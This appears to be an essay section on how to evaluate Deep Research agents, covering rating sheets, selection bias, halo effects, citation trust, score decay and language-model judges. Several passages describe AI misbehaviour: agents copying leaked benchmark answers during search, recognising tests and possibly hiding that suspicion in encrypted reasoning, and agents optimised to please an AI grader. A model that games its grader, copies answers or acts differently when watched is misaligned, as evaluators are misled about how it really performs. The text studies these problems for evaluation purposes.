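Evaluators also often cite the correlation between their scores and a second measure of the same quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, calls this convergent validity. For instance, the automatic score in *DRBench Pro* ranked agents in nearly the same order as the experts did. This is useful evidence, but two measures can share a bias. If both reward breadth, their scores will agree even on a report that covers everything but gets the important figure wrong.

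Coverage is hard to get right because users don't state everything they need. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, from choosing products to collecting research. For each task, at least three people worked out what the user had asked for and what else the user would reasonably expect. One user wanted a quick market check before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. The plan fails if local rules forbid such rentals. GPT-6 Sol wrote that the property had to be legally eligible, but didn't check the rules.

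Unstated needs of this kind accounted for about 29% of the deductions among four high-scoring agents. A sheet written only from the wording of the request would have missed most of these. In just over half of the cases, the missing point appeared in the agent's messages or searches but never reached the user.

### What happens when failures choose the questions

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing any question. On 200 questions, it will fail about 40. The developer keeps those 40 as a test, rewrites the agent's instructions and runs all 200 questions again. If the new instructions have no effect, the agent will still pass about 32 of the 40, raising its score on this test from 0% to about 80%. It will also fail about 32 of the 160 questions it passed the first time, so its success rate over all 200 will still be about 80%.

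This is regression to the mean. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), on bias and noise in selection decisions, gives a formula for its size. If the scores have no systematic bias, the expected move back towards the average is

(1 − λ) × distance from the average

where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose the average question scores 60, one question scores 20 and λ is 0.5. The expected score on a rerun is 40, with no change to the agent. When failures are completely random, λ is 0 and the expected score is simply the average, as in the example above.

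Real failures are usually a mixture of consistent and random ones. If the agent always fails 20 of the 200 questions and randomly fails one in nine of the other 180, it again fails about 40 in total. When the same agent reruns those 40, it fails the 20 hard questions again but passes about 18 of the others, so it scores about 44%. The developer can measure this effect by rerunning the old version alongside the new one. If the old version scores 44% and the new one 60%, the improvement is 16 points rather than 60.

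Selection also distorts the top of a ranking, because good luck helps an agent get there. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks, then scored them again on the other half. The first-placed model's original score was off by an average of 2.4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimate that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

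The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, and the same number of close competitors, it would be about 2 points. A typical Deep Research test has fewer tasks but also far fewer competitors, so the net effect is hard to guess. Picking the winner on one half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half avoids the bias.

#### Questions chosen against one agent

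Suppose agents A and B each fail 30 of 100 questions, and 15 of the failed questions are the same. If the failures repeat, a test made of A's 30 failures gives A 0% and B 50%, although the agents are equally good. If the test instead uses every question that either agent failed, it has 45 questions and each agent passes 15 of them, or 33%. This makes the comparison between A and B fair, but a third agent whose failures weren't used to select the questions would still have an advantage.

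In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this with 18 language models. They took four existing tests, removed the questions that were easy for one model, and scored all the models on the rest. Nearly all the models scored lower. On one test where most models had scored 80 to 90%, filtering with the strongest model left none above 45%. Models built on the same base as the filtering model lost the most, and the ranking changed with the choice of filtering model.

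The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Selecting questions that good agents fail picks up difficult questions, but also ones with ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. Someone should check the answer key for every question that all the agents fail. The models in this study chose between fixed answers, so the size of the effect won't carry over to long reports, but the reasons for it apply to any test built from failures.

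#### Keeping the selection fair

The simplest precaution is to use old failures only as ideas. Once the evaluator knows that an agent ignores conflicting rebates, someone can write new questions with the same trigger without running any agent on them first. If old questions have to stay, the evaluator should:

- run every agent afresh, including the old version;
- collect failures from several agents, preferably including some that aren't in the comparison;
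- include the matched controls;
- add a random sample of ordinary requests.

Only results on ordinary requests show what users can expect. If conflicting official pages matter in 5% of requests, and an agent handles 40% of those well and 90% of the others, its overall success rate is 87.5%. A developer should still try to raise the 40%, but a buyer who sees only that number would badly underestimate the agent.

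### Does good writing raise the other ratings?

The halo effect can lead a reviewer who finds a report clear to rate its evidence and caution more highly as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists it among the classic effects in human essay rating, along with strictness, a preference for middle scores and drift over time. The halo effect is a particular problem for a rating sheet built around failure modes, because the developer can't tell which qualities are weak when they all get similar scores.

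Similar scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect. A few reports in the consulting benchmark got a zero on every criterion, and a report based on made-up data may deserve those scores. A small experiment can distinguish a halo effect from deserved scores. The evaluator makes two altered copies of some reports, one without the utility's rebate figure and one with better prose but the same content. Different reviewers then rate each version. The averages below are invented, and the items come from the specimen sheet.

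| Item | Original | Without the utility's figure | With better prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Handling of the two rebate figures | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 7. Support for the recommendation | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 8. Certainty of the wording | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 9. Work left for the homeowner | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Removing the figure lowers item 6 sharply, as it should, and lowers item 9 a little because the homeowner now has to look the figure up. Better prose can fairly raise item 9, since useful advice is easier to find in a clear text. The rise in item 7 is suspicious because the evidence is the same. The evaluator would first check whether the editor had added a missing step to the argument and, if not, would rewrite the item.

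*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) similarly compares scientific texts with versions paraphrased by a language model. Raters tended to find the paraphrases clearer and more exciting. They also slightly preferred the paraphrases for authenticity, which the model's instructions hadn't mentioned. This is consistent with a halo effect, in which clearer writing raises other ratings, although a paraphrase can change more than clarity. The raters differed a good deal, and they preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts.

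Elangovan and colleagues cite product design research in which appearance strongly influenced people at first and in one-off tests, but mattered less as they used the product. Most report ratings are one-off tests. A homeowner who uses the report to get quotes will find gaps that a reviewer who reads it once may miss.

#### Length and number of citations

Ordinary users seem to like long answers with many links. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who compared two chatbot answers based on web searches. The users asked their own questions and didn't know which model had written which answer. The fitted coefficient for length was 0.33, which means an answer one unit longer on the study's normalised scale has about a 58% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The effect of length was about half as large for simple factual questions.

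Answers with more citations also tended to get higher ratings, almost regardless of whether the citations supported the text. On a sample of about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, so answers with many citations may also have been better in ways the statistical model didn't capture.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, randomly assigning whether people saw the answers with or without reference links. The links raised trust, even when they were broken or made up, and by just as much.

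This experiment also shows why a reliable scale isn't enough. Participants rated whether an answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and their ratings on the five items were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha was above 0.87). The scale may measure trust very well, but it isn't a good measure of accuracy, because adding invented links to an answer raised its score.

Researchers' preferences look different. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between cited answers to scientific questions. After controlling for the answers' length and content, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while a more even spread over different sources raised it by 1.8. Length had no significant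 effect. The effects had the same direction in a smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with or working on a PhD, who also penalised citations that didn't match the reference list.

So padding and decorative links probably inflate experts' ratings less than the public's. But the evidence comes from fairly short answers, and a 20-page report gives reviewers more reason to judge by appearance. Longer reports also aren't reliably better. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of 203 everyday and professional tasks, found no consistent gain in quality from more output across 12 agents. In *DEER* (2025), report length had almost no correlation with the quality scores of 800 reports, but those scores came from a model judge.

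Stating a length limit in the request is better than statistically correcting the ratings for length. All agents then work under the same limit, and a report that exceeds it loses marks only on the item for length. A statistical correction can remove real differences in quality, because a report that covers installers' questions as well as rebates has to be longer than one that covers only rebates.

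### Do reviewers open the links?

If reviewers don't check the sources, their ratings for evidence can only reflect how well supported the report looks. No published study appears to have measured how often experts open the links in the Deep Research reports they rate, but studies of other readers suggest they may seldom do so.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references most often, but only on about 12% of them, and still mostly gave satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. Clicks are even rarer in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview. These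 people had no duty to check anything, so the 1% mainly suggests that readers of a finished report may rarely check its sources.

Expertise alone doesn't ensure that raters check the sources. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers (77%) said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Peer reviewers are unpaid and usually assume that a colleague has read the cited papers. A paid rater with a fixed list of sources to open will probably do better, but the evaluator shouldn't assume so. Hou and colleagues' researchers had access to the cited papers but may not have read them all.

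An evaluator can record which links a reviewer opens and ask for the sentence that supports the claim, which is hard to find without opening the page. Evaluators can also plant errors. Huang and colleagues tested their automatic checker this way, by changing prices, slightly altering names or substituting a less relevant page, and it caught 91% of the changes. For reviewers, an evaluator could plant one false citation in each of ten practice reports. If reviewers find only four of them, their evidence ratings deserve little weight until the procedure improves. The evaluator should exclude the altered reports from the agents' results.

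### A score has a date

Huang and colleagues also measured how quickly a report's score changes over time. Their method compares each claim with the live version of the page the agent cited. They saved one set of answers to all 77 tasks and scored the same text immediately and again later.

| When scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

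The answers' score fell 7.6 points in a month because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed. Inconsistent scoring can't explain a drop of this size, because when the researchers scored another fixed set of answers five times, the results stayed within a range of 0.74 points.

Fresh answers didn't show the same decline. When three agents did the tasks twice, 30 days apart, and reviewers scored each run soon afterward, the average scores showed no systematic fall. The agents' ranking stayed the same, as did 87.4% of the pairwise orderings on individual tasks. Live pages therefore don't prevent a fair comparison if all the agents do the tasks and all the reviewers score them at about the same time.

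Suppose a developer has reviewers rate last month's reports from the old version next to today's reports from the new one. If the tasks age as quickly as these did, the new version could appear almost 8 points better without any improvement. Rerunning the old version on the same day as the new one removes this advantage.

A reviewer can check an old report against saved copies of the pages to see whether it was right when the agent wrote it, which is the fair test of the agent. Checking the live pages shows whether the homeowner can still rely on the report. A good report might date each rebate figure and identify those likely to change, and a reviewer can rate that without waiting a month. If a page has disappeared, Huang and colleagues record the claim as unverified, not false, which seems right to me because the agent may have read the page correctly.

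How quickly a report goes out of date will vary with its subject. EverydayBench includes shopping and travel, where prices change daily. A report on corrosion inhibitors should stay current much longer, so the 7.6 points can't be generalized to other topics.

### Agents that find the answers

Many tests are on the web, where an agent can find them while it works. Copying a published answer makes a question easier for a reason unrelated to research skill, which Messick calls irrelevant easiness.

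Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this on six sets of medical exam questions. They distinguished between search results that only point to the test, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Most of their runs used Alibaba's Tongyi agent because its full record is available.

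On MedMCQA, an old and widely copied test, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found the leaked one, and 79% of the time at the next step. Leaks were rarer on other tests, and the researchers estimated the largest overall score inflation at about 4%. Finding only the question or its source didn't consistently help.

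Their results for Gemini Deep Research are harder to interpret. For 60 of 100 questions from another exam set, MedQA, it opened pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so copied answers can hardly have added more than two points. It may have scored 97% without search because these old questions were in its training data, a form of contamination that search records cannot reveal. A third agent, Valyu, opened no such pages for MedQA, but it did for 78% of questions on a test written from medical abstracts, which its own search system covers.

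None of this is visible in a final answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search the logs of agents on several benchmarks. On one test of web tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a research paper. From the logs, they also discovered, only after paying for the runs, that people had mistakenly included examples from the test that one customer service agent was taking in the instructions supplied with it.

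Tests of long reports have no single answer to copy, but they can still leak. An agent might find the published rating sheet, which lists the required facts, or the expert report that the items came from, if there is one. For the heat pump question, a web page explaining that a good answer gives both $3,000 and $2,000 would be enough to ruin the test.

Evaluators can keep the questions and sheets private, and read the list of pages each agent opened. Blocking the test's own website only partly helps, because exam questions also turn up on forums and study sites. Wang and colleagues recommend having all agents search the same isolated collection of pages. This also stops the pages from changing, but it makes the test less valid, because an agent that searches only a few thousand saved pages never has to deal with the dead links, advertising and half-relevant results of the open web, which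 are part of the job. A sensible combination is to compare agents on saved pages and then run a smaller set of private questions on the live web.

#### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also work more carefully if it suspects it is being tested. Failure scenarios are especially likely to raise that suspicion, because a request with two neatly contradictory documents looks like a trap. There is little evidence on this for research reports. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which tests whether agents break rules to reach a goal, searched 1,680 runs for remarks about being tested. Most matches were ordinary uses of words such as "evaluator" or "simulation". Some were clear cases, mainly from one Gemini model, and in these the agent usually behaved safely.

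A word search can't find a suspicion that the agent never expresses, and some models encrypt part of their reasoning. The share of runs in which the agent says it suspects a test is therefore a lower limit. The evaluator can reduce the risk of the agent recognising the test by writing requests the way users write them and by mixing traps with ordinary questions. The evaluator can also compare the results with real requests for which official pages disagreed. If an agent mentions the conflict in 80% of the test questions and 40% of the real cases, the test overstates how careful the agent is in practice, whether or not it recognised the test.

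### Do better ratings mean better decisions?

People usually want a research report to help them make a decision, so the strongest support for a rating sheet would be a trial in which readers of higher-rated reports made better decisions or fewer errors than readers of lower-rated ones. No such trial appears to have been published for Deep Research reports.

Evidence from related fields gives reason to doubt that higher ratings always mean better results. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu to a one-level menu, but were faster and made fewer errors with the one-level menu. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work that found evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. Neither result is about reports, but they show that preferring something and working better with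 it each need their own evidence.

Some medical trials could serve as a model. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) refers to randomised studies of AI help with prescribing antibiotics and of chatbots as medical assistants for the public. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians decided how to treat patients in short case descriptions, with AI advice on all but one of the first four cases. The researchers separated cases with good advice from those with poor advice, and estimated how good the decisions would have been if everyone had followed the AI.

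That last comparison would be especially useful for reports, because a rating of the report alone can't predict whether readers will use a correct figure or be harmed by a wrong one. Suppose 90% of the reports given to homeowners contain the correct rebate to plan on, but only 65% of the homeowners put that figure in their budget. Many readers must have missed or distrusted it. A poor report can also do no harm if its reader phones the utility.

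A trial for the heat pump could give homeowners the same request and, at random, a report that experts rated highly or one they rated poorly. A third group would use an ordinary search engine. Everyone would then write down a budget, choose questions for the installer and say how sure they are. The evaluator would compare the budgets with the correct figures and record the time taken. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that outcome measures can have the same weakness as ratings, since AI can raise a score through fluent or wordy text. The accuracy of the budget is therefore a safer outcome measure than a grade on an essay about heat pumps.

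If half of the readers of poorly rated reports get the budget right, and 65% of the readers of highly rated ones do, about 170 people per group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That calculation assumes that readers' results are independent. With only one report in each group, the result might depend on a single misleading sentence, so the trial needs several reports per group and somewhat more readers. It would still need far less expert time than the 240 rating sheets in the earlier cost example, because homeowners can take part without special knowledge and a program can mark the budgets.

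## Can a language model fill in the sheet instead?

Evaluators use model judges mainly because expert time is expensive. The 240 sheets in the earlier example cost about $20,600 to fill in by hand. In *DEER*, one model rated each report on 101 items and another checked its claims against the cited pages, for 50 cents to a dollar per report. At that price, 240 sheets would cost $120 to $240, so the evaluator could afford to score every run of every agent and rescore them whenever the sheet changes.

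### Setting up the judge

For item 6 on the specimen sheet, the evaluator gives a language model the homeowner's request, the report, the question about the two rebate figures and the five anchors. The model returns a rating and a short reason in a fixed format that a program can read. The evaluator can also supply saved copies of the two official pages so that the model can check the report against them. An expert's note might add that the utility pays the rebate, so its $2,000 figure is safer to plan with.

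The model can receive the items all in one request or one at a time. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents free software that sends each item separately to limit the halo effect. It also shuffles the answer options, because many models are sensitive to their order, and accepts "cannot assess" as an answer. Every rating comes with a reason, which helps a developer find the passage in question, but the model may have produced the reason afterwards to justify the rating.

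### DEER: expert notes helped more than 101 items

DEER has 50 tasks in 13 fields. Experts wrote each task by turning a hard short-answer question from Humanity's Last Exam into a request for a report. The 101 items are based on 80 existing standards for reports and papers, and they are the same for every task. An expert also wrote guidance for each task, listing concretely what a good report on that subject should contain, and a second expert reviewed it. The judge scores every item from 1 to 10.

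To test this method, the researchers collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. Five models then rated the same reports in stages, with more help at each one.

| What the judge had | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on the better of two reports | Agreement between the five judges (ICC for one judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request for an overall rating | 0.63 | 68% | 0.48 |
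| Plus a list of main qualities | 0.66 | 77% | 0.37 |
| Plus the 101 items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.38 |
| Plus the expert guidance | 0.73 | 84% | 0.56 |
| Experts compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% | |

The 101 items alone barely changed the correlation, and the judges agreed with one another less than they had without any help. The correlation improved when the judges had the guidance, and the choice of judge mattered less, since the standard deviation of the five correlations fell from 0.16 to 0.06. A detailed form evidently doesn't supply knowledge of the subject. Experts still have to write the guidance, but only once per task, and the judge can then use it on any number of reports.

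The gap between 0.73 and 0.81 may be larger than it looks. If the researchers compared each judge with the average of the two experts, the judge had an advantage, because an average contains less random error than one person's ratings. A third expert compared with that average would then have reached about 0.85 (0.81 divided by the square root of 0.905). This could also explain why the judges agreed with the experts on 84% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on only 79%.

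### What a high correlation can hide

Like a human reviewer, a language model that always scores reports two points higher than the experts do can correlate perfectly with their scores and still pass too many reports when the pass mark is fixed.

Correlation can also stay high when the judge misses a rare but serious failure. In an invented example, the judge and the experts score 45 reports from 1 to 10. They give identical scores to 44 of them, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The last report contains made-up data, and the experts give it a 2 while the judge gives it an 8. The correlation is still 0.84, which is higher than the correlation between DEER's experts.

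The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, ran into lenient grading with models from late 2024. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tests in which a model writes step-by-step instructions for a laboratory project. One task was to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more meant the plan was feasible. The judge graded each answer ten times, and the institute used the median.

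Experts then checked a small sample of the petunia plans that the judge had passed as feasible, and marked down more than 70% of them. The usual problem was the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The grading instructions required the plan to name it, but the judge often accepted a generic one. Grading ten times couldn't fix this, because the judge made the same mistake each time.

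Pencharz and colleagues nevertheless report that their automatic grades correlated strongly with expert grades, after several rounds of changes to the instructions. Uniform leniency wouldn't lower that correlation. The 70% is a rough figure from a small sample, and a plan could lose marks without becoming infeasible. The experts also checked only the plans that had passed, so the figure doesn't measure how many good plans the judge had failed. The judge could have failed some, because it gave low scores to valid methods that weren't in its instructions.

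### Errors planted on purpose

When a judge and an expert prefer the same report, their reasons may differ. The expert may have rejected the other report because of an invented reference, while the judge gave the longer text a higher score. Planting an error makes the judge's reason clearer, because the two versions it scores are identical except for one damaged passage. The evaluator also knows which version is worse, whereas experts comparing whole reports agree on only about 70% of pairs. A judge that scores every report harshly gains no advantage, because it marks down both versions.

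In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from the work of strong agents. A language model inserted 140 errors in the agents' reasoning, 132 in their use of tools and 200 in their reports, one at a time. Two people checked that each damaged version contained the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Fourteen judges then scored the original and damaged versions separately. A judge was counted as catching an error only if it gave the original the higher score.

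The table shows the percentage of errors that five of the judges caught. Faithfulness and groundedness errors are, broadly, cases where the agent's work doesn't match its evidence.

| Type of error (number planted) | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: analysis (40) | 30.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning: structure (29) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 20.7 | 31.0 | 48.3 |
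| Reasoning: faithfulness (71) | 19.7 | 33.8 | 21.1 | 23.5 | 38.0 |
| **All reasoning errors** | 26.4 | 37.1 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 45.7 |
| Tools: structure (11) | 63.6 | 90.9 | 81.8 | 54.5 | 36.4 |
| Tools: faithfulness (67) | 59.7 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Tools: groundedness (54) | 46.3 | 37.0 | 51.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| **All tool errors** | 54.5 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 28.0 | 27.3 |
| Report: relevance (58) | 39.7 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
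| Report: faithfulness (83) | 51.8 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 30.1 | 43.4 |
| Report: expression (30) | 43.3 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| Report: synthesis (29) | 55.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 31.0 | 65.5 |
| **All report errors** | 47.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 46.5 |

The best overall results among all fourteen judges were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tools and 47.5% for reports. The judges had different weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, was best on reasoning but caught only about a quarter of the tool errors. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, caught none of the 140 reasoning errors but 39.5% of the report errors. GPT-5.4's 90.9% is high, but it represents only ten errors out of eleven.

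A tie counts as a miss, so a judge can score below 50% without doing worse than a coin toss. Judges will often give the same rating to two long reports that differ in one passage. A tie does less harm than a preference for the damaged version, but the judge still hasn't caught the error.

When the judges rated single passages instead of whole reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro's catch rate rose from 32.5% to 56.9%, and GPT-5.4's from 38.0% to 55.3%. Rating whole reports still worked better for spotting text that had drifted off topic, which may not be obvious in any one passage.

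Rating several qualities separately also caught more report errors than giving one overall score, by up to 33.7 percentage points. This result seems to favor detailed sheets more than DEER's does, but part of the gain may come from ties being rarer, since an average of several ratings can take more values than a single rating.

All of these judges now have successors. A language model also wrote the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves. Instead of relying on old results, an evaluator can plant a few dozen errors in current reports and test the intended judge on them.

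### Items that call for judgement

Two language models acting as judges can disagree most on the items where an expert's opinion would be most useful. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score three Deep Research agents on 65 questions about AI research, using 931 yes-or-no items. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the items about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. The researchers sorted the items by keyword, so the categories are rough. The disagreement rates also don't show which judge was right, and both may be wrong even where they agree.

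The share of items passed, weighted by importance, depended heavily on the judge:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% |

Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. In the benchmark's original study, an older Claude model had put OpenAI slightly ahead. The Gemini judge scored OpenAI 15 points higher than the Claude judge did, but Grok only 4 points higher, so subtracting a fixed amount from every agent's score wouldn't make the two judges' scores match.

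Models do worse still at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored with confidence at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points, and almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

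Baig and colleagues found two causes. Swapping the order of the proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but it was the only one of five models to improve under both ways of presenting the proposals.

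Unlike a report, a proposal has no findings to check, and the researchers' preferences don't show which project would have succeeded. The 60% is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can confirm a tax credit. It is more relevant to items such as "How well does the evidence support the main recommendation?", where a report can answer the request neatly and still rest on a poor choice of method.

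### Consistency and its limits

A model judge has advantages over a panel of experts. It can rate every report on every question, so the same reviewer scores every agent. It doesn't get tired. An evaluator who finds a badly worded item can also correct it and have new ratings the same day.

Repeating the ratings is cheap but may not help much. On 80 chatbot answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a panel of three or five runs of Gemini 3 Flash gave the expected rating at most 1.1 percentage points more often than a single run. The same method made GPT-5.4-nano 2.0 to 4.1 points worse. A panel of three different models gave the expected rating 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone, because it included much weaker judges. These results give little evidence that a bigger panel can replace a better judge. However, Rao and Callison-Burch tried each setup only once, and a language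 model had written the expected ratings, so the small differences may not hold up in a repeat test.

#### Does a judge favour its own work?

Hong found that current models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution. The evidence is less clear for comparisons between agents. GPT-5.2 was the judge for DEER's main results, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored highest of 16 systems for fulfilling the request, sound analysis and coherence. The judge may have favoured its own model's reports, or those reports may have been the best. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 came last of four models on the same qualities, so the judge can't simply have rewarded everything from GPT-5.2. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, the Gemini judge gave Gemini's agent a smaller lead than the Claude judge did.

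An evaluator can test for favouritism by adding a judge from a company that has no agent in the comparison. If an agent's lead disappears in the second judge's scores, experts should read the agents' reports before anyone announces a winner.

#### Agents that learn to please the judge

The problem gets worse when a developer uses the judge's ratings to improve an agent. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model review ten scientific papers from a one-line instruction. Gemini 3 Flash graded the reviews on ten yes-or-no items, and a model rewrote the instruction to fix the items the reviews failed. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for instructions written by an expert.

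When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of reviews, the rewritten instructions raised the score only from 0.58 to 0.74, while the expert's instructions scored 0.78. The rewritten instructions helped, but probably by less than the first judge's scores suggested. With only ten papers, the small differences between the rewritten and expert versions could be chance.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at optimizing for what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wants. In a Deep Research report, that might mean more headings, more citations and a confident summary. A developer who trains an agent with one judge should measure its progress with another, and also have experts rate some of the reports.

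### Dividing the work between model and experts

Model judges seem best suited to narrow checks where they are given the answer or the source. In DEER's citation check, GPT-5-mini receives the relevant parts of a cited page and up to 20 claims that cite it. Its F1 score, which falls when the model misses cases or raises false alarms, was 87 out of 100 against expert labels. HelpBench's automatic rater also matched experts better on facts than on tone. Narrow checks can still go wrong, as in DeepTRACE's implausible finding that 97.5% of statements were unsupported. Some of the higher agreement on yes-or-no items may also come from having fewer possible answers, as when Sharma and colleagues merged categories.

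For the heat pump sheet, the judge could use the answer key and saved pages to fill in items 1 to 5 for every report and every run. Experts would write the notes for each question and rate items 6 to 9 on a random sample of reports. The judge could rate those four items too, but the evaluator would treat its ratings as provisional. Experts would also look at cases where two judges disagree, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend, and at reports close to the pass mark.

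Evaluators can use the random sample to correct the judge's average. Suppose an agent has written 80 reports and the judge gives them a mean of 72 out of 100. Experts rate 20 of them, chosen at random, and give a mean of 61. The judge's mean for the same 20 is 74, which is 13 points higher, so the corrected mean for all 80 is 59. The disputed and borderline reports have to stay out of this calculation because they aren't typical. Each agent also needs its own sample, since a judge can be much more lenient with one agent than with another.

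How much expert time this saves depends on how closely the judge agrees with the experts. If its ratings have the same spread as theirs and a correlation of 0.73 with them, 20 expert ratings plus the judge's 80 are about as precise as 30 expert ratings alone. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be about as precise as 50. At DEER's level of agreement, the judge saves about a third of the expert ratings on these items. That is useful, but far less than one would expect from the price per report.

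DEER shows that expert notes help a judge, and the institute's spot checks uncovered leniency that ten repeat gradings had missed, but none of these studies compared a mixed evaluation with one done entirely by experts. An evaluator could make that comparison on a small scale by having experts complete every sheet for ten questions, then checking whether the mixed method would have led to the same decision about the agents. The evaluator would need to repeat the check whenever the developer replaces the judge model, because a stricter or more lenient version would change every agent's score.
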